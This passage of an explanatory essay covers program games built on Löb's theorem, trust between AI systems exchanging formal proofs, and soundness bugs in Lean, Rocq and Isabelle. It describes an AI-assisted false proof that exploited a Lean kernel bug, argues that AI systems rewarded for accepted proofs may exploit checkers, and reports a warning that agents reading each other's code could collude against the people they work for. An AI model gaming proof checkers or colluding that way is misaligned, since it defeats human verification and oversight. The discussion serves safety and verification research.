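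For a particular proof of known length, PA can confirm that no shorter proof favours defecting. Löb's theorem requires this claim for any proof that might exist, so checking the shorter proofs doesn't repair the argument for an unlimited search. With a limit of k symbols, PA can prove the claim, because it follows from Con(n) for an n somewhat larger than 2k, but the proof may again be too long for the program to find.

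The program can avoid the difficulty, as FairBot does, by searching the whole list for a proof in favour of cooperating and defecting only if there is none. If it finds one, it cooperates, even if there is also a proof in favour of defecting.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues give FairBot with a limit the name DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, but couldn't prove it. Exchanging C and D in the code of either program gives the other, which suggests that they should act in opposite ways. However, this doesn't exchange C and D in the proof system, where it might be easier to prove that a program cooperates than that it defects.

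Duclaux and colleagues removed this obstacle by choosing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. Their system is PA with two extra constants, one for each action. They add an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which is which, and include it in both orders. Exchanging the constants therefore turns any proof into another proof with the same number of symbols, which is how they measure length. They also name programs so that the exchange turns a program's name into the name of its mirror image.

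If both programs have the same limit, the argument is short:

1. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects against it. Exchanging the constants turns one of these statements into the other.
2. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. DupocBot would then have found a proof of a false statement, which is impossible in a sound system.
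4. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

This holds at every limit, including the smallest. Both programs fall back on their defaults, but neither has to prove that the other's search fails, so the argument doesn't depend on how long such a proof would be.

The argument relies on soundness. Duclaux and colleagues prove that their system is sound from the fact that the ordinary whole numbers satisfy its axioms. They do this in the proof assistant Lean 4, whose own logic is stronger than PA, so the proof shouldn't reassure anyone who seriously doubts PA. For this match, consistency would be enough because both programs are sure to halt. If the system contained a contradiction short enough for both searches to find, the result would be reversed, with DupocBot getting 0 and CupodBot 3.

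The Lean formalisation has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. The authors designed the definitions and theorem statements, and AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Lean checks each proof step by step, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proofs. A reader still has to check that the definitions mean what they should, and every result depends on ten of them. Berns's Lean library for the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues is simpler in this respect because its searches have no limit, so it doesn't need to define the length of a proof.

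### Matches that depend on an open question

The Lean formalisation leaves some matches undecided because their outcome depends on the length of the system's shortest proof that it has no short contradiction. One of these is CupodTrollBot against DupocBot. CupodTrollBot defects if it finds a proof that its counterpart's code is exactly CupodBot's, and otherwise cooperates. No such proof exists for DupocBot, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. But DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove, within its own limit, that CupodTrollBot's search fails. Such a proof would give a proof of Con(n), for an n slightly below k, with only slightly more than k symbols.

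The limited PrudentBot has the same difficulty. It runs both of its searches in the same system and with the same limit, so it has to prove that a search as long as its own fails when the counterpart meets DefectBot. The outcomes for large limits are:

| Match, with both limits equal to k | If the required proof doesn't fit | If it fits |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot and CupodTrollBot | DupocBot gets 3, CupodTrollBot gets 0 | both get 2 |
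| PrudentBot and DupocBot | both get 1 | both get 2 |
| PrudentBot and its copy | both get 1 | both get 2 |
| PrudentBot and CupodBot | PrudentBot gets 3, CupodBot gets 0 | both get 1 |

CupodBot's match with CIMCIC depends on two such proofs and has three possible outcomes. Duclaux and colleagues assume by default that the required proofs don't fit within the length limit, but they call this a convention.

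If the proofs don't fit within the limit, the limited PrudentBot fails against its copy, as the unlimited one would without PA+1 for its second search. Duclaux and colleagues write that with limits "there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget", which is true in their framework because every program uses the same system. In a framework that allows different systems, a programmer could still use PA+1 for the second search. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it can prove Con(n) for any n by substituting n, which takes about log n symbols. The programmer can therefore avoid a very long search by trusting one more axiom.

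## AI systems that accept each other's formal guarantees

Finding a proof can take exponential time, while checking one takes a single pass through it. A program can therefore avoid a long search by getting the proof from its counterpart. AI systems that exchange software could do the same.

Suppose AI system A sends system B a program to pay B's bills, a specification that the program never pays out more than $10,000 in a day, and a machine-checkable proof, written in a proof system T, that the program meets the specification. B could take A's word that the proof exists, check the proof, or accept that everything T proves is true. How much B has to trust T depends on which it does.

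### What B has to believe about A's system

To take A's word, B has to believe that A has a proof and that T isn't wrong about this program. T's consistency is enough for the second belief, because the specification requires that something never happen, and a consistent system can't prove a false claim of that kind. A promise that the program eventually pays every invoice would need more than consistency, since a consistent system can prove that something will happen when it never does, as in the match with SearchBot.

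If B checks the proof and it uses only axioms that B already accepts, B doesn't need to believe anything about T, because it now has a proof in its own system. Any contradiction among T's other axioms is irrelevant. But if the proof uses an axiom that B doesn't accept, checking it shows only that A was honest about having a proof in T, and B still has to trust T. A can avoid this by using a weaker system that they share, as two FairBots with different axioms do.

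But B can't check a proof that doesn't exist yet. Suppose B wants A to choose its software from now on, and A will run any program that T proves will keep to the spending limit. To approve this arrangement in advance, B needs to establish that if T proves a program will keep to the limit, it will. For the spending limit, this amounts to establishing that T is consistent.

### The Löbian obstacle

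Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) why B may be unable to prove the general claim. They mainly considered an AI that designs its own successor and wants to be sure the successor will make good decisions. The same problem arises between A and B if both use T.

Let W be a program that pays out $1 million on its first day. By running W step by step, T can prove that W isn't safe. The general claim covers W along with every other program, so if T proved it, T would also prove this:

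> If T proves that W is safe, then W is safe.

By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that W is safe, and T would be inconsistent. A consistent T can therefore prove such a statement only about programs it already proves safe. B can't rule out that T is inconsistent, and if it is, A would find a proof that W is safe and run W.

Giving A a stronger system doesn't help. If A's system proves everything that B's does, and B could prove that A's system is always right about safety, then B could also prove the same of its own system.

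According to Filan, an agent that could prove that its successor's proofs are good could probably have found those proofs itself, so it is unclear what the successor is for. Researchers nicknamed this problem the "Löbstacle". Filan suspects that working on it got people thinking about Löb's theorem before anyone applied the theorem to cooperation, though none of the people involved has confirmed this to him.

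Giving B an axiom of self-trust would make its proof system inconsistent. Let T* be PA together with, for every statement φ, the axiom "if T* proves φ, then φ". The diagonal lemma allows these axioms to refer to the system they belong to. Löb's theorem holds for T*, and each axiom is the assumption that the theorem requires, so T* proves every φ, including ⊥. An axiom saying that whatever PA proves is true would be harmless, because it covers only proofs in PA, not proofs in the larger system it creates.

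B could instead act on proofs of "if PA is consistent, then this program is safe". Whenever B can prove this, "this program is safe" is a theorem of PA+1, so B is in effect using PA+1. To approve another agent that works the same way, B would have to prove that PA+1 is consistent, which raises the same problem for PA+1 that B had with PA.

### Trusting only weaker systems

B can get around the obstacle by using a stronger system than A does. PA+3 has the consistency of PA+2 as an axiom. If B reasons in PA+3, it can prove that a program is safe whenever PA+2 proves it safe, so it can approve A if A acts only on PA+2 proofs.

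The drawback is that the systems get weaker with every step. A can approve only an agent that uses PA+1 or less, and that agent can approve only one that uses PA or less. If an AI kept designing its own replacement, each replacement could prove less than the one before.

A and B also can't approve each other in this way, since each would need a stronger system than the other's. Using two systems, as PrudentBot does, solves part of this problem. If both agents pay bills based only on PA proofs, and use PA+1 only to decide whom to approve, each can prove that the other's payments are safe. But approving an agent is also an action, and it rests on a PA+1 proof, so neither can prove that the other will approve only safe agents.

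Another approach doesn't require proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. It sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected payoff would choose to keep their own properties over time. B would then only need to expect A's choices to be good on the whole. That may be a reasonable basis for delegating, but it isn't the formal guarantee B wanted.

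### Contradictions in proof assistants

If B checks each proof as it arrives, it avoids the Löbian obstacle but has to rely on its checker. People who write formal proofs in proof assistants such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean likewise rely on the kernel, the component that makes the final check. All three proof assistants have at some point accepted a proof of a contradiction.

Isabelle's problem came from definitions. It allows a constant to have separate definitions for different types of object, so a user can define something in terms of itself without noticing. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) recounts that in 2006 Obua found Isabelle accepted such definitions even when they led to a contradiction. Some years later, Kunčar and Popescu found that definitions of new types could hide a circular definition from the checks then in use. For example, a user could declare a statement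 c, then define a type whose only elements are "true" and the truth value of c. The type has one element if c is true and two if c is false. If the user then defined c to mean that the type has two elements, c would be true exactly when it was false.

Kunčar and Popescu devised stricter checks and proved that they prevent such contradictions. *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2020) later gave a machine-checked proof that a logic with these overloaded definitions is consistent.

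Rocq, formerly Coq, has had a series of such bugs. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2024) puts the average at one critical bug a year. *A proof of false in Coq* relied on an older bug, in which a fast method of calculation went wrong for types with more than 255 constructors (the basic cases from which a type is built). Version 8.4.6 fixed that bug.

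A more recent bug concerned recursive functions. Rocq must ensure that these always finish, so it checks that each call works on a smaller piece of the input. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026), part of this check looked only at functions that call themselves and ignored calls between functions defined together. A function that never finishes could therefore pass, and could be used to define a number equal to its own successor. The proof of a contradiction needed no extra axioms, and Rocq's command for listing a proof's assumptions showed nothing unusual. The bug first appeared in version 8.20 and lasted until 9.2.0. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* credits Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with the discovery.

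Lean had two kernel bugs in one week of July 2026, and AI models helped find both. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean (2026), this bug posed no new danger, because only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had cruder ways to cheat.

The second was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted the proof. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* says that the developers had a fix ready within an hour.

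The bug was in how the kernel handled data types nested inside other data types. The kernel replaces the nested type with an auxiliary one, but in doing so it dropped parameters that the type never uses, without checking them. Kumar's file put an invalid expression in one of these parameters. An earlier stage of Lean would have caught it, but the file bypassed that stage and sent the definition straight to the kernel.

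The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda examined the expression that the kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made nanoda accept it. A week before the report about Lean, Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug and a fix was out. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

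### Inconsistent theories and faulty checkers

In an inconsistent theory, a contradiction has a valid proof. Every correct checker accepts that proof, so the only fix is to change the theory. Isabelle's circular definitions were close to this case because Isabelle's own rules for definitions allowed them.

In the Rocq and Lean cases, the checker accepted something that was not a proof under the theory's own rules. The postmortem therefore calls the Collatz bug an implementation mistake, not a flaw in Lean's theory. A checker without the bug would have rejected the file, and users can recheck their old proofs once the kernel is fixed.

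An error outside the kernel can also lead to a false theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited an error in the code Lean uses to cut up strings of text. Lean's kernel doesn't run that code, but a user can choose to let compiled code settle a step of a proof. The user must then also trust the compiler and its libraries.

If T is inconsistent, even an honest A might find a false proof and send it to B. A faulty checker does harm only when someone gives it a file that triggers the fault, which people seldom do by accident. An AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted may do it much more often, since exploiting the checker can be easier than proving the theorem.

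*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a 2026 online post by Max and Thomas, describes a bet between them. Both expect AI models to cheat in Lean. Max, who has a background in security, bet $256 that within a year an AI-generated proof with a hidden flaw would withstand at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean users. Thomas, who writes tools for Lean, bet against it because those users can inspect a suspicious proof in many ways. Reviewers of the Collatz file, including the AI model Claude, did notice the cheating.

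### Independent checkers and verified kernels

The recommended way to check an untrusted Lean proof is now to use a tool called comparator. A's file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, so comparator processes the file in isolation and exports the finished proof as plain data. It then compares the exported theorem with the statement B wanted proved, and the kernel checks the proof. This protects against tampering but not kernel errors, and the Collatz bug got past comparator (Lean, 2026). Lean's developers recommend upgrading nanoda as well, and plan to invest in more independent checkers.

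A second checker helps most if it was written independently of the first. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes a checker written in Lean itself that can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. But its code for nested types was translated from the official code, so it had the Collatz bug too. Nanoda was written separately, and fooling it took a second bug.

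Developers also test their checkers on false proofs. Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, for example, supplies a wrong rule for reasoning about whole numbers, which a correct checker must reject. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes a proof of a contradiction that passes Rocq's built-in audit but fails in coqchk, a separate checker. Rocq's developers list this bug as unfixed.

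The most thorough approach is to prove that the checker is correct. Carneiro has verified parts of Lean4Lean and found a kernel bug while doing so, but the proof doesn't yet cover inductive types, the family of data types behind the Collatz bug. Sozeau and colleagues have gone further with Rocq, verifying a type checker, the part that decides whether a proof is valid, for a close relative of its theory. *Candle*, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light, goes further still. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* reports a proof, extending to the machine code, that every theorem the system exports is valid. The developers carried out this proof in HOL4, another proof assistant, so a sceptic could still question whether HOL4 is sound.

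Gödel's second theorem limits how much such work can establish. A system can often prove that a checker follows the system's rules, since this is a claim about a particular program. But if the rules are consistent, the system can't prove that they are. The Rocq checker's proof therefore assumes normalization, as *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023) notes. Normalization means that every calculation in the theory ends, and it implies consistency.

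A proof of consistency has to come from a stronger system, as it does for PA and PA+1. Rocq arranges its types in a series of levels called universes, and *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) points out that the most one can hope for is to use the theory with n+1 universes to prove that the theory with n is consistent. Carneiro had earlier proved Lean 3 consistent by assuming ZFC and any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. That proof doesn't apply directly to Lean 4, because the theory has changed.

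B can get good evidence about its checker by running several independent checkers and keeping them up to date, but its confidence in the theory has to rest on something other than a proof in that theory. Still, the known failures of current proof assistants have come from definitions and code, and nobody has found a contradiction in ZFC or PA.

### Proposals for AI with guaranteed safety

Some researchers want AI safety to rely much more on formal proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that an AI system should come with a mathematical model of the world it acts in, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm instead of showing that none will occur.

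A proof of this kind is reliable only if its assumptions hold. The proof system must be sound for the kind of claim being proved, and the checker must work. The specification must rule out everything the people who wrote it would regard as harmful. The model must include every part of the world through which the system could cause that harm.

Critics think the specification and the model are much more likely to fail than the proof system. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, gave an early version of this argument in answer to a question from Schmalz (2012). He had never seen a soundness bug in a theorem prover spoil a piece of work, but had often seen work spoilt by "unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties".

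Levine gives examples that fit both parts of the criticism. In one, an AI tool for mathematicians produces a correct proof, but of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. In another, a delivery drone sets a pizza down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the destination. One could prove that this drone always delivers to the place marked on its map, and checking the proof would not reveal the danger.

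Even computer hardware doesn't always match its mathematical model. The post about the wager mentions Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads the same part of a memory chip so often that it changes data stored nearby. A proof that assumes memory is reliable doesn't cover such attacks.

B's payment program has the same weaknesses. It could meet its specification and still pay $9,999 a day to a thief. The proof would also be worthless if the program counted a day's payments in dollars and received a bill in another currency, a case the model left out.

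A claim of formal verification can depend on many assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed one such claim by the company Succinct, which said it had formally verified part of SP1, a system for proving that a computer program ran correctly. The claim depended on Lean's kernel being correct and on a faithful translation of the official description of the processor. It also depended on the system's memory behaving consistently and the links between its components working. These last two assumptions concern the product itself, and a buyer who saw only the words "formally verified" might well have thought that the proof covered them.

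Paulson's experience was with people who wanted their proofs to be right, so it is weaker evidence about proofs from an AI system that might be looking for a flaw. The Collatz file shows that soundness bugs deserve more attention now than they did in 2012. But they are easier to fix than a mistake in what B asked to have proved, because a second checker can expose a faulty kernel, while no checker can detect that B asked for the wrong thing. According to the wager, users should treat definitions with as much suspicion as new axioms, since a subtly wrong definition can make a correct proof meaningless.

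### Neural networks and readable source code

The programs in the literature on program games are short, and their code specifies when they cooperate. FairBot's code makes it cooperate if a certain proof exists, so PA can prove this conditional, which is the premise required to apply Löb's theorem.

A neural network has source code too, but most of it is a long list of numbers adjusted during training. The rest is instructions for multiplying and adding these numbers, with no line like "if PA proves that X cooperates". PA can prove what the network returns for one input by going through the arithmetic, but this is no better than running the network. A useful proof would have to cover a whole range of inputs, and there is no obvious way to shorten such a proof. Levine calls present AI systems illegible because even their engineers often can't follow how they reach a decision except by reading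 the text in which they reason. Newer models increasingly reason without writing such text.

This is one reason to exchange proofs about programs rather than about the AI systems that write them. The neural network in A can write the payment program and search for the proof by any method, and B doesn't need to understand A because an ordinary program in B checks the proof. But the guarantee covers only the payment program, not what A will do next.

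Views from 2026 differ on how closely program games describe AI agents. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld says these games could model some future dealings quite literally. A charity might publish the source code of the AI system that allocates its donations, for other donors' systems to read and respond to. But owners have to want this transparency. Trading programs already compete for large sums, and their owners keep the code secret because one trader's gain is usually another's loss. In auctions, the seller often publishes the rules while the bidders reveal nothing.

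Oesterheld is more cautious about programs that rely on proofs, because it is unclear which real programs anyone could prove much about. Filan treats such programs as a model of agents with good beliefs about each other, beliefs that may fall short of proof, and hopes that something like Löb's theorem still holds for these agents. Oesterheld agrees that the model is then more of a metaphor. Eisenstat observed that Löb's theorem fails when "provable" means "at least 95% likely", which counts against a simple version of Filan's hope.

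Levine also considers program games a natural model for AI agents that do business with each other, but warns that agents able to read each other's code could cooperate against the people they work for, in ways those people could neither match nor detect. Levine suggests that an agent meeting an unfamiliar program use a logical inductor, as in the repeated version of Troll Bridge. Such an agent could estimate how likely its counterpart was to cooperate, and would not have to defect merely because it had not yet found a proof.
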